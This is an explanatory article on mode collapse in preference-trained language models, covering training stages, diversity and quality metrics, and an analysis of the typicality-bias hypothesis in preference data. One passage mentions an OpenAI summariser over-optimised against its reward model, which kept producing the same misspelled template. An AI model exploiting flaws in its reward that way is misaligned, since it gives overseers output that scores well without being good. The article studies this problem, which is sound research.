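# Mode collapse from preference training in language models, and whether prompting can restore variety

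## How preference training works and what loss of variety looks like

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many that would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model was asked for a joke about coffee five times, in separate calls. All five replies were the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

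Repetition of this kind shows up mainly after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Much of that is preference training, which fits the model to raters' judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text. Their proposed remedy is verbalised sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. They make three claims: that raters have the bias, that the bias causes mode collapse, and that the prompt brings back what the model learned before preference training. Each claim needs its own evidence, and judging any of them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

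### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model therefore defines a distribution over answers, and asking the same question again draws from that distribution again. A setting called temperature adjusts the token probabilities used in the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower one favours likely tokens more strongly, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature 1, a joke with a probability of 0.5 would come up five times in a row in about 3 per cent of trials, and a joke with a probability of 0.9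 would do so in about 59 per cent.

In **pre-training**, the first stage, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next, over a very large body of text. This objective favours variety where the text is varied. If a phrase continues a certain way a tenth of the time, the model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of a tenth. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

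**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) keeps the same objective but changes the training text to example answers of the kind developers want. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with their summaries for SFT. An aligned model is one that has been through SFT and, usually, further training on preferences or rewards.

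Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose one. Developers therefore collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 such comparisons. From these records developers train a **reward model**, a language model with an output layer that yields a single score, r(x, y), in place of next-token probabilities. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

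P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. Only the difference between the scores matters, so they don't show whether either answer is good in itself. The scores also reflect anything that predicts the raters' choices, so if raters tend to prefer long or familiar answers, those answers will score higher.

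**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) then trains the model against those scores. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. On its own this would be a poor target. The best possible strategy would put all the probability on whichever answer scored highest, including answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT, and maximise

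average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π produces, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. In the distribution that maximises this objective, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e², or about 7.4, so small but consistent differences in reward can shift a lot of probability.

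**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. At that optimum, an answer's implied reward can be written in terms of its probability as β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a constant that cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The model still learns the raters' leanings because it trains on the same data.

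**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** replaces the rater with a program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs code against tests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes two lines of Olmo 3, an open family of models, that were trained with SFT, then DPO, then a checkable-answer stage on roughly 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. The reward in this last stage doesn't depend on human taste, but the stage can still narrow the output, because a model that solves every problem by one correct method gets the same reward as a model that uses five.

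### Narrow answers and similar answers

The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produced only a few types of picture. In statistics, the mode is the most probable value. The definition includes the word "acceptable" because a model that stops giving wrong answers also produces a smaller range of answers, and nobody would want the wrong ones back. "Model collapse" usually refers to the decline of models trained on other models' output, although *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for the loss of variety in fine-tuning.

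Loss of variety among the answers to one prompt is different from growing sameness across prompts, users and models. Kirk and colleagues measured the first by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scoring the variety within each set of 16 and averaging the scores. They measured variety across prompts by taking one answer from each of the 500 sets and scoring the variety of that collection. A model with one fixed reply per prompt would score zero on the first measure but might score well on the second if its replies suited their prompts.

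Models from different companies can also give the same answer. In a blog post on their work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all replying with the same coffee joke. *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered "Tell me a funny joke" by saying that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. These are single replies, so they don't show how often each model repeats itself. They still matter for any proposed remedy, because a prompt could yield five different jokes but give the same five to everyone who uses it. Each user would then get variety, but the users as a group would gain much less.

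### Observations from 2022 to 2024

The discussion of mode collapse in language models owes much to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture. Janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied nearly the same way each time, that there was no single answer, and often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on one token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

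Janus also found that raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and that at 1.9 the text became nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared. Changing the prompt helped more. When Janus's prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of numbers than davinci did, though this worked much less well in a chat format. This was early evidence that prompting could restore some of the missing variety, at least for random numbers.

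The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and corrected the claim in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to a comment on that update, which cites OpenAI's description of its models, the company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top score, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. The observations still stand, but they are no longer evidence about RLHF in particular. Janus continued to hold that RLHF could have the same effect, and pointed to an OpenAI summariser that had been optimised too far against its reward model and repeatedly wrote summaries in the same misspelled template.

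A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003. The fixation on 97 did not recur, and the base model did not consistently spread probability more evenly over the next token. Commenters were not persuaded. One reported that text-davinci-003 wrote far more monotonous poetry than its predecessor, and argued that next-token probabilities were the wrong thing to measure, because a model can vary its wording freely and still end every story at a wedding party. Neither side could settle the cause, because there were so few prompts and OpenAI had not disclosed its training data.

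Kirk and colleagues had the advantage of controlling the training. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and compared summaries from the SFT model with summaries from the same model after RLHF. Answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF, both in word sequences and in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings (numerical representations that place similar sentences close together). A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no meaningful difference. Variety between answers to different prompts also fell, but by much less. However, GPT-4 as judge rated the RLHF summaries higher, including on news articles unlike anything in the training set.

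When the researchers raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, quality fell as expected, but variety among answers to one prompt fell as well. This was surprising because a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The formula for the ideal optimum therefore does not reliably predict the result of a real training run. The study's baseline is the SFT model, so it does not measure any variety lost during SFT. Initial tests on general instruction-following showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed low entropy, meaning probability concentrated on few outputs, as a characteristic of RLHF models.

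In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) studied how using such models affects people's writing. They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics: 100 without help, 100 with suggestions from davinci and 100 with suggestions from text-davinci-003. Each model contributed about a third of the text in its essays. Similarity between the essays' key points, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.1536 for the unaided essays, 0.1578 for those written with davinci and 0.1660 for those written with text-davinci-003. Only the last group differed significantly from the unaided one. The increase in similarity came from the model's text, while the sentences the writers composed themselves stayed as varied as before.

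The shift is small but measurable, and it arose even though the writers could reject every suggestion. Attributing it to preference training requires caution. A commenter on the reply to Janus pointed out that text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, and the reply's author revised the post. If the commenter is right, the two groups of writers used models that differed in pre-training as well as in later training.

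### Where variety matters

Loss of variety is easy to see in creative writing. Zhang and colleagues asked for stories opening with the words "Without a goodbye" and printed three of the results. In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Any one of them might satisfy a reader, but a writer looking for several ideas would get only one.

Loss of variety can make simulated populations inaccurate. A researcher who uses a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents needs minority opinions to appear in roughly their true proportions. If the model gives the most common opinion a thousand times, the results misrepresent the population, even if each reply looks plausible.

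A similar problem affects synthetic training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, one per request, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 32.8 per cent without this training to 30.6 per cent with it. They attribute the fall to mode collapse, which makes the questions repetitive, but poor-quality questions could also lower accuracy.

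Repeated attempts at a problem are more likely to produce a success when they vary. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, 16 attempts have a 99.7 per cent chance of producing at least one. If all 16 follow the same line of reasoning, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT alone may be the better choice for repeated attempts and for red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

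A user who asks a question once, when it has one right answer, wants the model's output concentrated on that answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56 per cent of single attempts and the fully trained reasoning version in 93 per cent. Given 16 attempts, every version they tested solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems. Training had mostly made an existing ability reliable. The share of lost variety that consists of discarded errors depends on the task. On short programming problems, narrowing among correct programs accounted for 38 per cent of the loss. On a test of following precise instructions, where many different texts can satisfy the same constraints, narrowing among correct responses accounted for 83 per cent.

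## Measuring variety, quality and coverage

To test whether a prompt restores variety, a tester compares answers from the existing prompt with answers from the new one. The result depends on how the tester collects the answers and the formula used to score them, so it makes sense to settle both and score the existing prompt before changing it. Each variety score also needs a quality score, because some of the variety that training removes consists of errors.

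### Rules for a fair comparison

Both sets should come from the same prompts, and the prompts should allow several acceptable answers. Both should contain the same number of answers, N, because larger samples include more of the rare answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed verbalised sampling, held N equal across the methods they compared. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 answers per prompt, which took 30 calls with direct prompting and six when each call asked for five answers.

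When 30 answers come from six calls of five answers each, the variety score should cover all 30 together, since a prompt may return the same five jokes on every call. Answers from one call depend on each other, so these 30 answers are weaker evidence than 30 from separate calls. Testers can avoid overstating the evidence by averaging over many prompts and treating each prompt, rather than each answer, as one observation when they estimate error.

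Prompting methods that produce the same number of answers can use different amounts of computation. Requesting answers one at a time in a conversation makes the model process the whole history at each turn, and requesting reasoning first produces extra text. The tester should therefore record the tokens used and set the same length limit for each answer.

Models being compared also need to be sampled at the same temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A shared temperature isolates the effect of training but may suit one model better than another, so comparing them at several temperatures is more informative. Karouzos and colleagues also removed any reasoning text so that the scores covered only final answers.

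### Questions with a known set of answers

Variety is easiest to measure when the valid answers can be listed. "Name a US state" has 50. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 40 questions of this type, each with at least 20 valid answers, and drew 100 answers to each. Two of their measures are:

coverage = different valid answers in the sample / all valid answers that exist

precision = valid answers in the sample / N

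Coverage gives the same credit to an answer that appears once as to one that appears 50 times. The effective number of answers, which comes from entropy, takes frequency into account. If qᵢ is the share of the sample that consists of answer i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

A sample spread evenly over n answers has an effective number of n. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are California and 10 are Texas. Coverage is 2/50, or 4 per cent. The entropy is 0.325, which gives an effective number of about 1.4, so the sample is only a little more varied than one answer repeated 100 times. If the 100 answers were spread evenly over 25 states, coverage would be 25/50 and the effective number would be 25. The middle column below shows why both measures are useful.

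| Measure | 90 California, 10 Texas | 76 California, 1 each of 24 others | 4 each of 25 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number | 1.4 | 3.7 | 25 |
| Pairs of answers that differ | 18% | 42% | 97% |

A program that picked states at random with equal probability would cover about 43 of the 50 in 100 draws, so full coverage is not a realistic target at this sample size.

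In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to a model's probabilities. They define validity as the total probability of all valid answers, and diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the number of valid answers that exist. On that scale, the California and Texas sample has a diversity of 0.03 and the even sample 0.5. They report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, which gives it perfect validity and almost no diversity on that question. Their definition of diversity assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable.

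### Distance from a reference distribution

Some uses, such as simulated surveys, call for uneven proportions. The KL divergence, which appears in RLHF as a penalty, can also measure how far a sample is from a chosen reference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took their reference from RedPajama, an open collection of pre-training text, and compared it with the frequencies of the sampled answers. With Q for the sample and P for the reference,

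KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The order of Q and P matters. In the order shown, a state missing from the sample adds nothing to the sum, and the value mainly reflects answers that appear too often. Against an even reference, the California and Texas sample scores 3.59 and the sample spread over 25 states scores 0.69. In the opposite order, KL(P ‖ Q), one missing state makes the value infinite, because the formula divides by that state's share of the sample, which is zero.

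Analysts avoid the infinity by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every count, but the amount can dominate the result. For the California and Texas sample, adding 1 to each state's count gives KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.96, while adding 0.01 to the same counts gives 4.98. The order shown above, KL(Q ‖ P), also becomes infinite if the sample contains a single answer that the reference lacks, such as "Toronto".

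KL also depends on sample size. With 100 draws, a perfect sampler from a uniform distribution over 50 states would still score about 0.3 on KL(Q ‖ P) by chance. Two KL figures are comparable only if they use the same argument order, smoothing, reference and sample size.

### Scoring open-ended text

Nobody can list every good joke about coffee, so measures for open-ended text compare the answers with each other. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its balanced form,

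ROUGE-L = 2 × length of that sequence / (length of text A + length of text B)

"The coffee filed a police report" and "the coffee called a police officer" have six words each and share four in the same order, "the coffee a police". Their score is 2 × 4 / 12, or 0.67. A lower average across pairs indicates more varied wording.

Another approach counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The simple version divides the number of different n-grams by the total, but that ratio tends to fall as texts get longer and common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length:

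EADₙ = U / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)]

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items expected from T random draws out of V equally likely ones. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n from 1 to 5.

Semantic diversity uses embeddings to compare meaning:

semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

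The diversity score is near 0 when the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they are unrelated. Zhang, Yu and colleagues set negative similarities to zero so that these do not inflate the score. They used an OpenAI embedding model, while Karouzos and colleagues used an open one, so scores from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The calculation puts the similarities among K answers into a K-by-K matrix and divides it by K. It then finds the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction:

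Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

This score equals the effective number calculated from frequencies when every pair of answers is either identical or completely unrelated. Partial similarity between answers lowers the score. For example, if the embeddings of "California" and "Texas" had a similarity of 0.5, the 90-to-10 sample would score 1.3 instead of 1.4.

Another measure uses a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It equals 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts), so a score above 1 means that contradiction is, on average, more probable than implication. On questions about values, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictory answers reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

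Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD, which measures distinct n-grams, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who only counted n-grams would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

Embedding distance has a different weakness. An irrelevant answer is far from all the relevant ones, so replacing one of five coffee jokes with a paragraph about tax law would raise the semantic diversity score.

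### Counting only acceptable answers

A base model's errors raise its variety score in the same way. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, addressed this by measuring variety among acceptable answers only. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the inputs but leave open what the program should do with them, and drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they give identical outputs on all the tests. The resulting score is

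effective semantic diversity = different meanings among valid programs / number of programs drawn

For 100 creative-writing prompts, where no test can settle validity or meaning, GPT-4.1 mini scored each text's quality and each pair's similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair then contributes

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. With a plain writing prompt, the base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 70 out of 100 for unadjusted variety, but only 32 for quality and 10 for adjusted variety. The Tulu 3 version of the same model, after SFT and DPO, scored 31 for unadjusted variety, 89 for quality and 18 for adjusted variety. The programming tasks showed the same pattern. The base model had the highest variety when measured with embeddings, but very few of its programs were valid.

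Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models offer more useful variety than base or SFT models. The advantage over base models is clear for both creative writing and code, but the advantage over SFT models is less certain for creative writing. The paper reports a large effect there, but the adjusted scores in its appendix average 16.9 for both the SFT models and the matching DPO models. For code, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among valid programs than SFT models did, but still offered more useful variety because more of their programs were valid.

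Effective semantic diversity reflects how many different usable answers a fixed number of attempts will yield. Whether training has narrowed the range of good answers is a separate question, which requires a score calculated on the acceptable answers alone. Karouzos and colleagues address it by calculating semantic diversity twice, once on all the answers and once on the correct ones. The second calculation needs at least two correct answers per prompt, so a weak model may have no score on the hardest prompts. A fair comparison uses only the prompts on which both models gave at least two correct answers.

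The number of acceptable answers also affects the choice of formula. Dividing the number of different meanings by the sample size gives larger samples lower scores, because a model with a limited range of answers eventually repeats itself. Shypula and colleagues therefore use the share of pairs that differ when they compare only valid programs, since that share stabilizes as the sample grows. If invalid programs remain in the sample, their pairwise formula, as printed, counts a valid and an invalid program as a differing pair, so 16 copies of one valid program plus 16 failures would score 0.52. The writing formula avoids this by multiplying the two quality scores.

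### NoveltyBench and the use of models as judges

Two answers to an open-ended request differ in a practical sense if the second would be of any use to someone who has already seen the first. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote or selected, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

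The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To score a model, software uses the classifier to compare each answer in turn with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups among k answers is called distinct_k. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier outperformed measures such as ROUGE, but the paper gives its accuracy as only 79 per cent in the main text and 71 per cent in an appendix.

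A second score adds quality. It assumes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8, and gains nothing from a repeat:

utility_k = [(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)] · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.2, while ten different perfect answers score 10. Among the 20 models tested in 2025, Llama 3.2 1B produced the most groups, averaging 6.74 per ten answers, but its utility was 2.81. GPT-4o had 2.88 groups and a utility of 3.27. Gemma 2 2B, another small model, did well on both, with 5.66 groups and a utility of 4.63.

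Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 hand-picked prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so their answers probably understate human variety. Three leading models roughly matched the researchers' variety when they were asked repeatedly for a different answer, with their earlier answers kept in the context. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original increased variety only slightly. The benchmark does not show how much variety users want, and someone who asks for the best car to buy may prefer a consistent recommendation.

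NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a reward model and maps them to a ten-point scale using GPT-4's ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge creative writing. Either judge may have learned from its training data to prefer familiar text, and could mark down a good but unusual story. The tester would then see a loss of quality that readers might not notice. Human raters do not remove the problem, because the typicality hypothesis is that people themselves prefer familiar text. It helps to ask raters separately whether an answer meets stated requirements and whether they like it, and to have them check a sample of the answers that the model judge rejected.

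Human ratings of variety can also be unreliable. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked people to rate how different the two texts in a pair were, agreement between raters was 0.87 for stories and 0.86 for jokes but only 0.54 for poems.

### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure variety without embeddings or a judge. They show a base model the answers one after another and record how well it predicts each from those before it. If the answers are repetitive, the later ones become easy to predict. For the k-th answer, the surprise per byte of text is

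aₖ = −log₂ P(answer k | prompt, answers 1 to k − 1) / bytes in answer k

The researchers average over random orderings and take the last value, aₙ. Random characters would score highly on this alone, because no amount of context makes them predictable. The final score therefore includes a coherence term, C, which is low when the base model finds the individual answers improbable:

C = 2^(−average surprise per byte of each answer on its own)

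D = C × aₙ

Khoriaty and colleagues tested whether their new score agrees with human judgement on a benchmark that Tevet and Berant published in 2021. Some of its sets contain five different answers by one worker, and others contain five paraphrases of a single answer. A good measure should separate the two kinds of set with one cut-off. On the task where the new score did best, it classified 84.6 per cent of sets correctly, against 89.7 per cent for sentence embeddings and 74.6 per cent for distinct n-grams. On the other two tasks, it did slightly worse than distinct n-grams. The researchers chose the score's formula after seeing results on the benchmark, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well the score performs.

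After the researchers had fixed the formula, they ran a separate test on Olmo 2 7B. Like EAD and embeddings, it showed that variety fell after post-training, with the average score dropping from 0.481 for the base model to 0.281 for the final one. Surprise per byte depends on length, so they cut the answers to each prompt to a common length and discarded the 111 prompts, out of 300, whose answers were too short.

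The score also depends on which base model computes it. With Qwen2.5-3B, an artificial set of incoherent answers scored 0.29 and a coherent set 0.19, although the coherent set should have scored higher. The coherence term is also a concern for work on typicality, because it favors text to which a base model assigns high probability, which is how the hypothesis defines typical text. The surprise term has the opposite effect, but the two may not cancel out. For now, sentence embeddings are closer to human labels on this benchmark, and progressive conditional surprise is most useful as a second measure that does not share their weaknesses.

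## Testing preference data for typicality bias

The typicality hypothesis is a claim about raters: when two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the one that reads more like ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues put it forward in October 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, included their paper in its 2026 programme. They measure how ordinary an answer is by the probability a base model gives it. In their account, the reward that raters' choices imply is

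r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, π_ref is the base model, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The weight α measures the typicality bias. If α is zero, typicality does not affect how answers of equal merit compare. If α is positive, even a reward model that reproduced the raters' choices perfectly would favour conventional text. Training against that model would narrow the output by an amount that depends on both α and the KL coefficient.

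### The psychological sources

Zhang and colleagues draw on four ideas from cognitive psychology. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Processing fluency is how easily people take something in, and text that is easy to take in tends to seem truer and better. The availability heuristic leads people to judge things as more likely when examples come to mind easily. According to schema congruity theory, people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

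These ideas make a positive α plausible, but they give no estimate of its size, and some fit the rater's task better than others. The availability heuristic mainly describes how people estimate how likely or common something is, so applying it to liking requires a further step. Mere-exposure experiments vary how often a person has seen an item, whereas a base model's probabilities summarise a mass of text that no rater has read. A rater who sees the same coffee joke forty times in a shift may well tire of it. Some schema research also found the opposite effect: Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1989), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that people could rate products moderately at odds with their category more favourably than products that fitted it exactly.

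A fluent answer may be easy to read because it is well organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is judging its quality. A test of the hypothesis therefore also has to separate a preference for typical text from a preference for clear writing.

### The HelpSteer regression

The main test uses a dataset from Nvidia, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 raters in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines define a correct answer as one that contains no mistakes and covers everything the prompt requires.

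Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into a test of the hypothesis:

1. Take two answers to the same prompt that have equal correctness scores but different helpfulness scores.
2. Use a base model to compute the log-probability of every token in each answer, and average these over the answer's tokens.
3. Subtract B's average from A's to get the difference, Δ.
4. Across all such pairs, fit a logistic regression that predicts from Δ which answer has the higher helpfulness score:

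P(A scores higher than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αΔ))

Suppose A's tokens have an average log-probability of −1.0 and B's −1.5. Then Δ is 0.5, and an α of 0.57 gives A a 57 per cent chance of the higher score. The raters scored each answer separately, so the "choice" in this regression comes from comparing two scores.

The researchers ran the test with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then repeated it on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

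| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation of Δ | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 | +28 points |
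| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 | +29 points |

The results on matched pairs are very unlikely to be due to chance (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴), but the effect is moderate. With an odds ratio of 1.42, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival has about a 59 per cent chance of getting the higher score, which is about 9 points better than even. The paper describes the effect as an increase of 17 to 19 points, but that is the difference between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival and an answer one standard deviation more typical.

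On the full set of pairs, α is slightly lower but the odds ratio per standard deviation is higher. Both can be true if Δ varies about twice as much across all pairs as across matched pairs. Answers that differ in correctness would then also differ more in base-model probability, which suggests the probability partly reflects quality.

These estimates cannot go directly into the reward formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the regression uses the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a difference of 0.5 in the average is a difference of 50 in the total. At that length, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale, so the calculated effect of the bias on a trained model depends heavily on which figure is used.

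### The check on four more datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate scores for correctness, so for a broader check, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and used five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. People labelled two of the datasets, OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference has labels from mixed sources.

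According to the paper's text, the rate was 4 to 12 points above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The values in the chart run from 51.6 to 61.7 per cent, so some are below that range. With 2,500 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest value is not clearly above chance. If the chart's labels follow the order of its legend, TL;DR has the weakest results, at 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, while the other three datasets range from 56.2 to 61.7 per cent.

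This check does not control for quality. A base model usually assigns low probability to a garbled or irrelevant answer, and raters reject such an answer because it is bad. The rate could exceed 50 per cent even if raters had no preference for familiar text. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so most preferences in that dataset probably follow correctness. HelpSteer2 includes correctness scores, so Zhang and colleagues could have repeated the matched regression there.

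The UltraFeedback result cannot directly support a claim about human psychology, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time and with each other about 80 per cent of the time. All three favoured whichever answer came second. A model judge may also favour probable text because it is a language model.

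Rates below 60 per cent look small partly because raters are not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If every choice has the same probability of matching the person's settled preference, 68 per cent agreement implies a probability of 80 per cent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect predictor of settled preferences would then match only 80 per cent of the recorded choices, and an observed rate of 59 per cent would correspond to 65 per cent without the noise. The sample was small and the task was different, so these figures are only a rough guide.

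### Coherence, length and style

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. In the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Coherence is therefore the obvious candidate to explain why two answers with the same correctness score have different helpfulness scores.

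Coherence is also hard to distinguish from typicality in this regression. To measure the coherence of their own models' answers, Wang and colleagues used the perplexity of a base model, which is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The regression's predictor is a difference between two averages of this kind. A positive α might therefore mean only that raters find coherent answers more helpful. HelpSteer includes a coherence score for every answer, so adding those scores to the regression would be a simple way to check this. However, Zhang and colleagues report adjusting only for correctness.

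A regression that included coherence scores would be more cautious, but it could underestimate α. If familiar wording makes an answer seem more coherent than it is, the scores already contain part of the typicality bias, and controlling for them would remove that part from the estimate. Correctness scores have the same weakness, because fluent text tends to seem truer, so matching on correctness could also understate α.

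The prompts also limit the result. Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting information, and the average prompt is about 2,500 characters because many include a source text. An answer that stays close to the source will usually be more probable under the base model, and raters may reasonably find it more useful. Jokes and stories have no source text to follow, so the estimate may not apply to the writing where repetition is most noticeable.

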